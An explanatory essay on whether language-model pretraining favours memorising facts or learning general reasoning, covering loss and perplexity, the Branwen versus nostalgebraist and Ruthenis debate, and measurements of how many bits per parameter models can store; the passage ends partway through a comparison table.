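# Does language model pretraining favour memorised facts or general reasoning?

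## What does pretraining measure, and what would count as breadth or depth?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train it in stages. In the first and longest, called pretraining, the network learns to make these predictions from a very large collection of web pages, books and code.

Language models predict text better with more training and greater size, but people disagree about what the improvement consists of. One view is that storing more information about texts is an efficient way to predict them, so a bigger model knows more without reasoning much better or becoming more able to pursue a goal. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a model can reduce its errors by exploiting correlations between words without ever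 learning the reasoning behind them. The other view, which Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) sets out at length, is that rules that apply to many texts predict them more efficiently than memorised details do, and that errors cannot keep falling unless the model learns to reason. These views do not divide people neatly into two camps, since Branwen's later and openly speculative *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* treats too much memorisation as "the enemy of abstraction".

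### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token that sum to one. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of a network with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Training needs no human labels, because the correct next token is already in the text.

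The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which in a large model are billions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of text, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each parameter would have altered the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that makes those tokens more probable. Training repeats these steps many times to improve a single prediction score, and nothing in the procedure refers to facts, rules or reasoning. Throughout, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, never from its own earlier guesses, a practice known as teacher forcing.

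That single number is the loss, the average number of bits by which each next token surprises the model:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token at 1/4 costs two, and a token at 1/32 costs five. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, 2^L, and gives the number of equally likely options among which the model is in effect choosing. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report loss in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

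The textbook phrase gives five predictions to score. In the table below, only the 0.44 comes from Jurafsky and Martin, and the other probabilities are round numbers for illustration. Model A has learned ordinary English, and Model B has also memorised the title of Douglas Adams's novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish*.

| Next token | Model A: probability | Bits | Model B: probability | Bits |
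|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
| and | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| thanks | 1/32 | 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| for | 1/2 | 1 | almost 1 | about 0 |
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 | almost 1 | about 0 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **2.64** | | **1.2** |
| **Perplexity** | | **6.2** | | **2.3** |

Model B has more than halved its loss on this phrase, and it did so by storing a book title.

Per-token figures also depend on how a model splits text into tokens, which Taylor and McCoy try to correct for in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Suppose a third model treats "for all" as one token and has the same total loss as Model A on the whole phrase, 13.18 bits. That total is divided among four predictions instead of five, so the third model's loss per token is 3.3 bits and its perplexity is 9.8, although it predicts the text equally well. Comparing models in bits per character or per byte is safer, and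 on those measures both models score about 0.55.

### The loss that no model can remove

Some of the surprise belongs to the text. Human writers could continue most sentences in several ways, and a perfect predictor would still not know which way a given writer went. Write p for the true distribution of next tokens and q for the model's distribution. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, split the expected loss accordingly:

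expected log₂(1/q) = expected log₂(1/p) + expected log₂(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The second is the excess, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise.

Two sentences show the difference between entropy and excess. If a model gives "heads" and "tails" equal probability after "She tossed the coin and it came up", its loss is one bit, all of it entropy. Arora and Goyal use a sentence devised by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If a model asked who feared violence gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability, its loss is again one bit, but all of it is excess because a human reader is certain of the answer. Since the loss is the same in both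 cases, Arora and Goyal point out, nobody can compute the excess from the corpus without also knowing how sure a human would be.

Any model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, since the loss equals the entropy plus a term that is never negative. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among the models it compares, which is about 0.71 bits per byte. That is close to the 0.7 bits per character that Branwen gives for human guessers, but the texts differ and the human estimates range widely, so the match may be luck. The entropy also depends on how much earlier text the model can see, as *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) makes explicit. For example, if a story introduced a character's surname two thousand words ago, a model that can still see that page can almost certainly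 predict the surname, while one that can't has to guess.

Most of a good model's remaining loss is entropy, so a small change in the total can mean a large change in the avoidable excess. If the entropy is 2.0 bits per token and the excess falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the total loss drops by less than 5 per cent while the excess halves. Arora and Goyal estimate that increasing model size and data tenfold roughly halves the excess.

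But the excess includes bits from both missing knowledge and failed inference. For example, a model has a higher loss when it does not know who wrote *A Room of One's Own* or cannot work out who "they" are. The loss counts both kinds of bits equally and adds them up, so a falling loss curve is compatible with either side's account of what the model is learning.

### Held-out text, and why memorising is not the same as overfitting

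A model could score perfectly on its training text by storing all of it. For example, a lookup table with an entry for every passage in the corpus could give probability 1 to whatever came next, so its training loss would be zero. It would have no entry for a new sentence, and if it gave the true next word probability zero, its loss there would be infinite. *N-gram Language Models* (2026), another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, therefore says that models must be scored on held-out text, which comes from the same kind of source but isn't used in training. If test sentences leak into the training set, the scores look better than they should.

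A model overfits when its training loss falls in ways that do not lower held-out loss, which is a milder form of the lookup table's fault. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), an article from the research group fast.ai, describes the usual pattern with an image classifier that learns pet breeds over eleven passes through its pictures. Training loss falls quickly and held-out loss falls more slowly. With enough further passes, held-out loss would flatten and then rise.

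Pretraining mostly avoids this because the corpus is so large that a model often sees each text only once or a few times. Arora and Goyal note that the two losses are almost equal by the end of training. On a first pass, the model predicts each text before training on it, so even the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text, except where texts are duplicated.

Low held-out loss does not show that a model is reasoning. A fact learned from one training document helps the model predict every other document that mentions it, including held-out ones, so a model can memorise a great deal without overfitting. Low held-out loss does rule out a model that only looks up memorised passages, but a model could still achieve it mostly by storing a very large number of facts.

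### From recitation to agency

To predict text, a model might need abilities ranging from exact copying to pursuing goals. Each line below is hard to complete with confidence without the ability listed beside it.

| Ability | Text so far | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recitation | "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person" (a widely copied software licence) | obtaining |
| Atomic fact | "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" | Virginia Woolf |
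| Learned procedure | "4,817 + 2,596 =" | 7,413 |
| Reasoning on a new case | "Marek is taller than Odile but shorter than Ines, so the tallest of the three is" | Ines |
| Agency | "Replacing the fuse changed nothing, so before ordering a new motor I will test the" (a repair log whose earlier entries rule out everything but the switch) | switch |

In this dispute, breadth means growth in the first two rows, which would appear as better prediction of texts whose details the model has seen before. Depth means growth in the last two rows, which would appear as better prediction of texts whose details are new. Procedures fall between the two, since a model can store "2 + 2 = 4" as a fact but can hardly store every four-digit sum.

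Predicting text tests slightly less than the agency row suggests. To predict "switch", a model has to keep track of a goal and of what has already failed, but the repairer made the choice and faced the consequences. Under teacher forcing, each prediction is conditioned on what the repairer actually did, so the model never has to recover from a bad choice of its own. Next-token prediction can test whether a model has learned how people pursue goals, but a model that has learned this may still be unable to pursue one itself.

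The rows also overlap. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Paris is the capital of France". A model has to store this fact, since nothing else about France implies it. But to complete "The French president flew home to the capital," with "Paris", the model needs a general command of English as well as the stored fact. Reasoning can also draw on memory, as when a model applies arithmetic and logic to problems it has never seen, using rules and starting points it remembers from training. Merullo and colleagues therefore describe a continuum from memorisation to reasoning.

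A model can sometimes reproduce a passage exactly without having stored it. Researchers often count a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 word for word. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) examines the passages that pass this test in Pythia, a family of openly available models. Some are sequences like "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which a model can continue by counting, even if the sequence never appeared in training. The paper calls this "reconstruction". It uses "recitation" for passages with at least six copies in the corpus, and "recollection" for the rest.

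The largest Pythia model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest. Between the two, recollection grew from 4.5 to 11.3 per cent of all memorised passages, while reconstruction barely rose. So scale did increase memorisation of rare text, as those who argue for breadth would expect. But the templates were simple, and the smallest model already handled them almost as well as the largest. The count doesn't measure how either model handles harder patterns.

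### Three questions to keep apart

A toy calculation shows why the dispute needs more than one kind of evidence. Han and colleagues give strings such as "5+3=8;2+1=3" to show how a model can pick up the look of sums without learning addition. Suppose a computer writes endless strings of this kind, draws both addends at random from 0 to 9, and treats each answer as one token. No model can average less than 3.32 bits of loss on each addend, so the entropy is 6.64 bits per sum. The symbols add no loss once a model has learned the format. A model that has learned only the format and how often each total comes up has another 4.03 bits of loss on the answer, all of it in excess of the entropy. A model that can add has no loss on the answer, but neither does a model that has stored the hundred possible sums, so loss alone can't distinguish the two.

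The pretraining objective rewards the table of memorised sums and the addition rule equally here. Longer numbers would favour the rule, because the table grows with every digit and a model's parameters can store only a limited number of bits. Calculating how many bits each one needs would settle much of the comparison.

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) restates the standard result that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true distribution of text. It also acknowledges that no real model can be expected to reach this minimum, because optimisation, data and what the network can express are all limited. Knowing the minimum is not enough to predict which path gradient descent takes or where it stops, so researchers have to observe models as they train.

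A trained network can hold both a table of common sums and a routine for adding. It may answer "2 + 2" from the table and "4,817 + 2,596" with the routine. A correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. To find out, researchers have to change the question until the stored answer no longer fits, or disable the table or the routine inside the network.

Much of the disagreement arises because people answer one of these questions with an argument about another. The claim that ideal prediction requires understanding, which Branwen calls the pretraining thesis, is about what the objective rewards. It could be true even if gradient descent finds only surface correlations, as Han and colleagues worry.

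## Why do some expect lower loss to bring reasoning, and others only more facts?

Branwen argues that human writing depends on logic, on causes and on what other people know, even when it mentions none of these, so a model would have to capture them all to predict the text perfectly. Branwen's pretraining thesis also includes the claim that a model learns the easy patterns first, so as its loss falls, more and more of what remains to be learned is hard. If both claims are right and the loss keeps falling, the model must eventually learn to reason.

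Even firm sceptics tend to accept that a perfect predictor would understand what it reads. But they doubt that real training comes close to perfect prediction, and they think a model has easier things to learn before it gets there.

### The last bits

*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the descent in bits per character, roughly as follows.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
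|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| about 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces come |
| 3 to 4 | Real words, punctuation, plurals |
| below 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Word order, as in "Jefferson was President after Washington" |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |
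| about 0.7 | Human level |

On these figures, by the time a model's sentences begin to make sense, its loss has fallen four-fifths of the way from that of a model that knows nothing to human level. Everything most people would call intelligence must therefore develop during the remaining fifth of the fall.

Even there, each ability lowers the loss very little. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random has a loss one bit higher on this sentence than a model that is sure of "she". The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is 0.014 bits per character, in line with Branwen's figure of less than 0.02. Errors that show up only over longer stretches add even less to the loss, such as when a story calls someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead. Branwen estimates that such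 errors add less than 0.0001 bits per character, or one bit in about 1,700 words.

Branwen estimated in 2020 that models were still more than 0.4 bits per character short of human level. A gap of 0.4 bits could hold 4,000 separate abilities, each worth a ten-thousandth of a bit. His slogan, "the last bits are deepest", reflects his view that the gap consists largely of such abilities, including knowing that ice cream doesn't melt in the freezer, keeping an essay on track to its conclusion, and following the scheming of dinner guests.

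But the gap, like any excess loss, also includes missing knowledge. If a model has learned only the century in which someone was born, it has to spread its probability over a hundred years, which adds about 6.6 bits of loss. Storing the year saves those bits at every mention, more than six times what the pronoun rule saves each time. The pronoun rule applies in nearly every text, while a given birth year appears in only a handful, but there are a great many birth years to learn. The reduction in loss from learning something depends on how many bits it saves each time and how often it applies. By that measure, the last bits are a mixture of obscure facts and difficult inferences.

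Branwen partly concedes this by analogy with human decisions. He writes that people master everyday tasks one by one through practice, and that the rarest problems may offer too few examples to do better than memorise the answer. General methods are most useful for the problems in between, which are similar but not identical. If the same is true of text, the bits that most require reasoning lie partway down the tail, followed by a long stretch of plain facts.

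A model might also predict text well without reasoning as people do. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* suggests that a language model could rely on a massive collection of simple rules of thumb that together produce human-like text, with no general reasoning. Many people once thought that playing chess at human level would require human-like strategy, but it didn't. The essay admits that the case for needing human-like reasoning is more convincing for text than it was for chess. Its better argument is that training almost certainly doesn't find the shortest program that predicts text, so even if that program would reason, the trained model may not.

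Branwen called the thesis "logically impeccable" but said it felt too much like a magic trick. He worried that the necessary signal might require more text than exists, or that models might be too small or have the wrong design. He also thought a model might train well but only keep "absorbing more and more literal data and facts", without getting further.

He changed his mind because of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and was 117 times larger than GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. His explanation is that a large network contains many competing partial solutions. Those that memorise learn fastest, but they would have to grow enormous to handle a big enough corpus (his example is addition), so the general ones overtake them.

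He says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was nearer a quarter. If anything, this strengthens his argument, since the new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction. But his doubt returned in another form, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a way of training that would generalise well while "failing to memorize much data".

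### What the logarithm rewards

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) was much less impressed by GPT-3's results. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, he accepted that loss would keep falling, perhaps all the way to the entropy of text, and that a perfect predictor would have most human abilities, but he disputed how soon those abilities would arrive. He thought the abilities people care about might account for so little of the loss that nobody could measure their contribution without a far larger set of test texts.

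He also thought that the examples in GPT-3's prompts proved less than people supposed. A model can't learn French from a hundred pairs of sentences, so it must have learned French already, and the examples only showed that the task was translation. Experiments by another blogger, janus, supported this, because further examples stopped helping once a prompt made the task clear. And on most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller whose developers had trained it further on each task. As nostalgebraist recognised, a prompt can hide a model's abilities as easily as exaggerate them. But his argument does weaken the comparison behind Branwen's change of mind, since a bigger model may score higher partly because it is better at inferring what the tester wants.

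His account of what scaling does instead starts from the logarithm in the loss.

| Probability of the correct token | Rise in percentage points | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| from 1% to 2% | 1 | 1 |
| from 50% to 100% | 50 | 1 |
| from 98% to 99% | 1 | 0.015 |

Raising the probability a model gives the correct next token from 1% to 2% reduces loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, and nearly 70 times as much as raising it from 99% to 100%. Nostalgebraist concludes that a model improves first in its weakest areas and becomes passable at everything before it is good at anything. He expected a bigger model to make the same kinds of mistake less often, but not to show a new kind of thinking.

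The numbers are right, but the logarithm alone does not show that weak areas improve first. The loss is summed over tokens, so a one-bit reduction on a physics paper counts as much as one on clickbait. Weak areas improve first only if their loss is easier to reduce. It often is, because recognising that a passage is about ships is enough to double the probability of "harbour", whereas being certain of "harbour" takes a close reading. But where the loss is all entropy, as with the digits of a stranger's phone number, it cannot be reduced.

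The argument also doesn't favour facts over reasoning, since either can lift a probability from 1 to 2 per cent. It does matter for reliability. If a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that is right 98 per cent of the time at each step has a 13 per cent chance of finishing, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance. The success rate nearly triples, yet the improvement lowers the total loss over the 100 steps by only about 1.5 bits. Raising the probability of one rare word from 1 per cent to just under 3 lowers the loss by the same amount. So a model could have a very low loss and still fail at most long tasks.

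Nostalgebraist had some evidence for gradual improvement. OpenAI had reported that small models name George Washington as every American president and that only models with about 3 billion parameters can put presidents in order. He gave the smaller GPT-2 models a dated list of presidents and looked at how they ranked the possible next names. The correct name was often among their top ten predictions even when it wasn't first. A test that counts only right answers would show a sudden leap when the correct name ranked first, although its probability had been rising all along.

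He forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that people could already imagine giving to GPT-3, but their abstract reasoning would stay weak compared with their other abilities and would achieve little. When he published the draft, four months after writing it, he no longer endorsed all of it. He had claimed that scale almost never makes an ability appear suddenly, and that GPT-3's arithmetic was the only exception he knew. In an added note, he said he wrote this without knowing about BIG-Bench, a large and varied set of tests. Its organisers had shown two tasks on which models improved smoothly and two on which they improved abruptly at around 100 billion parameters. A later reviewer of the post added that PaLM, a Google model with roughly 500 billion parameters, seemed to improve abruptly on about a quarter of the BIG-Bench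 tasks.

By the end of 2022, in *gpt-4 prediction*, nostalgebraist accepted that some abilities appear suddenly and that nobody can predict their order. For example, GPT-3 needed more scale to do fairly simple sums than to translate skilfully between many languages. He still expected that for at least a year businesses would use GPT-4 about as much as GPT-3, and for roughly the same work. He offered OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024 as a test, since only one of the two forecasts could be right, and OpenAI did get that growth.

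The forecast about reasoning was also wrong, since language models now prove new theorems. The implications for pretraining are less clear, because those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, and his argument was about what lower loss would bring by itself.

### Cheap facts or shared rules

If a bit saved by memory counts the same as a bit saved by a rule, which one pretraining favours depends on how hard each is to learn. People argued about this in the comments under Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong that predicts no known method will lead to general AI.

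One commenter began with a version of the pretraining thesis. The commenter said their writing comes from parts of them that reflect, notice details and pursue goals over long stretches, so a model that predicted it well enough would have to contain many of the same algorithms. Ruthenis replied that this argument depended heavily on "sufficiently low" perplexity. In practice, he said, it is easier to lower perplexity through breadth, by "memorizing random facts", than through depth. He agreed that perfect prediction would require agency, but expected developers to run out of text and computing power long before training forced a model to learn it.

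The commenter answered that learning something that generalises lowers perplexity more efficiently than memorising more random facts and overfitting, at least for abilities that turn up everywhere. The commenter pointed out that models learn approximate addition rather than memorising every addition problem, and learn web development rather than memorising every website.

The reply introduced the word "overfitting", which Ruthenis hadn't used. A model can memorise facts without overfitting, so showing that overfitting is wasteful would not be evidence against his claim.

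The examples are better than the wording. For addition, learning the rule clearly beats memorising answers once the numbers are long. On a florist's home page, the markup, menu and layout follow conventions shared by millions of other pages, so a model that has learned them once can use them everywhere. No convention determines the phone number or the price of tulips, so even a model that has mastered web development will still lose bits on them unless it has seen them before. Nearly every page contains both kinds of information, and a model with spare capacity can learn both. The examples show that models learn some rules, but not that rules account for most of the improvement in loss, or that models learn the particular rules Ruthenis was asking about.

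The commenter thought pursuing a goal was more like the markup than the phone number, because traces of agency and reflection are almost everywhere in human writing. Ruthenis judged by what models could do at the time. He had expected models trained to reason step by step to find one compact procedure that would work at any length. Instead, each model seemed to manage only a limited length, and extending it took more and more training, as he would expect if models were memorising more templates.

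Another participant in the thread objected that failing to draw an ability out of a model is poor evidence that the model lacks it. A thousand worked examples had brought out long reasoning in a model that hadn't shown it before, which suggests that pretraining had supplied most of what it needed. Ruthenis answered that models had shown early signs of reasoning, since merely asking them to think step by step improved their answers, and that he knew of no such trick for agency. Models have since become far better at long tasks than he expected, with the help of later training. The two sides disagreed about how much ability models had before that training, and neither had denied that it could change their behaviour.

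A model can also generalise without learning much that is useful. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* takes this middle position, arguing that prediction does produce abstractions, but "indiscriminately". A model trained on every recorded chess game will learn to play well, but it will also learn to imitate bad players and to choose the openings that were fashionable in the decade the game seems to come from. The records fill several gigabytes, while Stockfish, a leading chess program, fits into 3 or 4 megabytes. The comparison is a little unfair, because Stockfish also searches through many positions before it moves. Still, learning the habits of weak players counts as generalisation, because they are real patterns that apply to games the model has never seen, and learning them lowers held-out loss.

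Nostalgebraist had noticed the same thing in prose, where a good part of predicting the text is working out which mistakes the writer is about to make and reproducing them. The pattern a model needs for this may be quite subtle, but it doesn't help anyone get the right answer.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that models are trained in pretraining to memorise the internet, where demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge. A model can't easily practise thinking without also being scored on knowledge.

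### What comes first depends on the text

How much factual knowledge and how much reasoning a model gains may depend mainly on its training data. In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes training as learning a long list of features, or regularities that help with prediction, starting with those that explain the most variation in the data. Mathematicians can prove this for linear networks, which are simplified so that their output is a weighted sum of their inputs. Millidge conjectures that ordinary networks behave similarly, but says he is "pretty uncertain" of the whole picture. On this view, a model ten times larger can learn ten times as many features, but each additional feature improves prediction less.

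*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (Millidge, 2026) argues that the list never seems to run out because natural data branches. Each broad distinction divides into finer ones, which are individually rarer but more numerous, and the two effects roughly cancel. Word frequencies follow this pattern. Any particular rare word, such as "mellifluous", hardly ever appears, but there are so many rare words that together they make up about as much of a text as a few very common ones. By contrast, a long record of tosses of a biased coin looks complicated, but the only thing to learn from it is the coin's bias. Once a model has learned that, making it bigger gains nothing.

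Arora and Goyal estimate that a tenfold increase in model size and data halves the excess loss. Suppose each tenfold increase also brings ten times as many features. A model that has learned 10,000 features then has one-sixteenth of the original excess loss left, and a model that has learned a million has one sixty-fourth. Learning the additional 990,000 features removes less than 5 per cent of the original excess loss.

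Millidge suggests, as a schematic figure he hasn't measured, that advanced mathematics is about the millionth feature a model learns from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On his account, the model first learns celebrity gossip, news and the styles of various internet forums. Mathematics comes so late mainly because ordinary web pages contain little of it, rather than because people find it hard. If developers filter the corpus and add synthetic mathematical text, the same features might move up to rank 100,000 or 10,000, and a model could learn them with a tenth or a hundredth of the resources.

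The stages in Branwen's "easy things first", from spelling to pronouns, run from easy to hard, but they also run from common to rare, and the two orders diverge in later stages. Millidge points out that for good models, difficult mathematics and code often have lower perplexity than random web text. Textbooks are formulaic, and each line limits what can follow, whereas bloggers go off on tangents, choose odd words and name friends whom nobody else has written about. If a model learned to predict its highest-loss text first, as nostalgebraist supposed, it would improve on blogs before textbooks.

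However, a model may have low perplexity on mathematical text without being able to do mathematics. A proof may consist of 500 routine tokens and one decisive step. Even if the model assigns that step a very low probability, the average loss will hardly rise.

Millidge suggests that large web corpora push models towards general patterns, so he does not side with those who expect only facts. He reasons that the same idea appears in hundreds of different wordings, and one shared representation takes fewer parameters than hundreds of separate ones. The commenter told Ruthenis something similar. But Millidge does not label the features in his list as facts or rules, so the finer branches might be the names of obscure beetles or techniques of proof.

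### Where the predictions differ

Ruthenis's claim depends on how much a model can store, because memorising is easy only while there is room. If models fill up early, patterns that apply to many texts should displace details that apply to few, as Branwen expects. Otherwise, a model can store both.

The two sides also disagree about how models will change during training. Branwen predicts that memorised solutions will dominate at first and that general ones will later overtake them, perhaps abruptly. A sceptic can accept this for arithmetic and grammar, because the training data contains so many examples of them, but deny it for rarer kinds of inference.

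A trained model that relies on many rules of thumb should make more mistakes when someone changes the names or numbers in a familiar problem. If the model has learned a procedure instead, it should still solve most of the changed problems, and it should use the same components of the network for related problems.

As loss falls, Ruthenis would expect knowledge to keep growing while general ability levels off, and Branwen would expect reasoning to account for a growing share of the improvement. Millidge's account implies that two models with equal loss on the same web text could reason very differently because one was trained on more mathematics. If he is right, removing trivia from the corpus or adding worked reasoning should improve a model more than the change in its average loss would suggest.

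*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* makes the most specific forecast, which is that newer models of this kind should barely improve at unfamiliar games at least as complex as chess, even as they keep improving on the usual benchmarks. A fair test would have to use base models, because if a model has since been trained on games or puzzles with reinforcement learning, its improvement might come from that training.

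## How much can a model memorise?

Since 2024, several research groups have measured how much a model can store, and their results range from about half a bit to four bits per parameter. Even at the top of that range, a large model can store only a tiny fraction of its training text word for word, but a very large number of facts.

### Counting bits with random strings

A model may predict a sentence well because it has stored the sentence or because it has learned English, so its loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of how much it has stored. It can predict random strings better than chance only by storing information about them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. The strings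 are independent, so a model cannot average less than 704 bits of loss on strings it has never seen. If its loss on a training string totals 304 bits, it must have stored 400 bits of information about that string.

The researchers add up these savings over the whole training set, then train the same kind of model on larger and larger sets. At first the model stores everything, so the total grows with the set. The level at which the total stops growing is the model's capacity. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method and checked it on 1,024 strings that their models had never seen, finding an apparent saving of less than a quarter of a bit per string.

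Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models with 16-bit parameters ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. One with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. The paper also uses models of 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but to test whether an outsider can tell which texts a model was trained on. Applying 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with billions of parameters is therefore an extrapolation.

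Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised models' average memorisation capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to pack the strings and because memorising a string takes many repetitions. One model stored about 3.6 million bits from most of its training sets but only 2 million from the largest, which had 8 million strings. Training ran for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so each string in that set appeared only about 250 times. Tan and colleagues also found that longer training helps. When they trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000.

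### From random strings to real text

On real text, a model can also lower its loss by learning the language, so Morris and colleagues need a way to subtract that. They compare the model with a reference model, which represents what a good predictor would know without this particular training set:

unintended memorisation of a text = log₂ (p_model / p_reference), or 0 if this is negative

Here p is the probability that each model assigns to the whole text. If a sentence takes 40 bits to encode with the reference model and 25 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 15 bits of it. If the reference model can calculate the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and predicts it as well as the trained model does, the memorisation score for that value is zero, even if it appeared in the trained model's training data.

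The group trained models on 64-token passages from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, after removing all duplicates. They used a stronger model with much broader training as the reference. As the training set grew, unintended memorisation rose at first, because there was more to store, then fell once the set exceeded the model's capacity. The group attributes this fall to the model replacing details of individual passages with patterns that many passages share. Models trained on the largest sets completed training passages word for word about as often as unseen ones.

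Each point on this curve comes from a separate model trained on a dataset of a different size, so the curve doesn't show one model memorising first and generalising later. The paper does, however, connect the turning point with grokking, a delayed switch from memorising to generalising in small models.

Held-out loss shows a related pattern called double descent. As the model or the training set grows, the loss improves, then gets worse, then improves again. Morris and colleagues found that it gets worse where the information in the training set roughly equals the model's capacity. Near that point, a model can still fit nearly every passage, but only by filling its parameters with details that worsen its predictions on new text. Beyond that point, held-out loss falls quickly. They suggest that a model that can't store each passage separately has to share information between passages.

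This result is consistent with the displacement Branwen expects, but it doesn't show that general patterns pushed out memorised details, because the measure counts common facts as generalisation. The reference model has also stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, so a model gets no memorisation score for storing it. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information more finely, into rules, atomic facts that no rule implies, and "excess memorization" of which examples happened to be in the training set. All three take up the same limited capacity. In the FineWeb experiments, information peculiar to the training passages fell, and rules, widely shared facts or both may have replaced it.

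The passages that models still memorised were unusual. In a 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity, passages with rarer words had higher memorisation scores, and 17 of the top 20 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, directly measured how much factual information language models store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun, and wrote biographies in ordinary English from these details. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and all the details together take 47.6 bits per person, plus a few for the name. The biographies also mention the city where each person works, but this adds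 no bits because the employer determines it.

One way to measure how much a model has learned from biographies is to count the loss only on tokens that state a fact, ignoring stock phrases such as "was born on". By this measure, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts from about 3.8 million of these biographies.

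An exposure is any statement of the fact, in any wording, so a single pass through a large web corpus might include a million exposures to the fact that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States. Variety of wording also matters. Models stored nearly as many bits when each person's biography always used the same sentences as when the wording varied. However, earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models trained on such repeated text can recite it but answer almost no questions about it.

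Several factors could explain why this estimate is lower than 3.6. Morris and colleagues count every bit a model saves from any part of a string, but Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, even though their models also use parameters to learn the English around them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models may also have needed more training, and they had to link each fact to a name that could appear in many different sentences.

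English and training time are probably not the whole explanation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on bare triples in the form (Paris, capital of, France), but with random contents. They tuned the training carefully, showed models each fact up to 40,000 times and required every answer to be right. For the six largest sets of facts, the smallest models that succeeded still held only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. The comparison is imperfect because these were tiny one-layer models.

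Basareh and colleagues also dispute the usual finding that capacity grows in proportion to model size. Outside the embedding table, the number of parameters their models needed grew much more slowly than the number of facts. But the table holds a row of numbers for each entity, so it grew with every new one and made up 99 per cent of the largest model. With the table included, bits per parameter levelled off.

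The figures differ for other tasks. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, trained models to distinguish 15,145 chosen strings of letters from all other strings of the same length. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels, which models could only memorise. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random 100-digit binary strings, some of which appeared far more often than others.

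| Measurement | What the model has to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.0 to 3.95, rising with training time |
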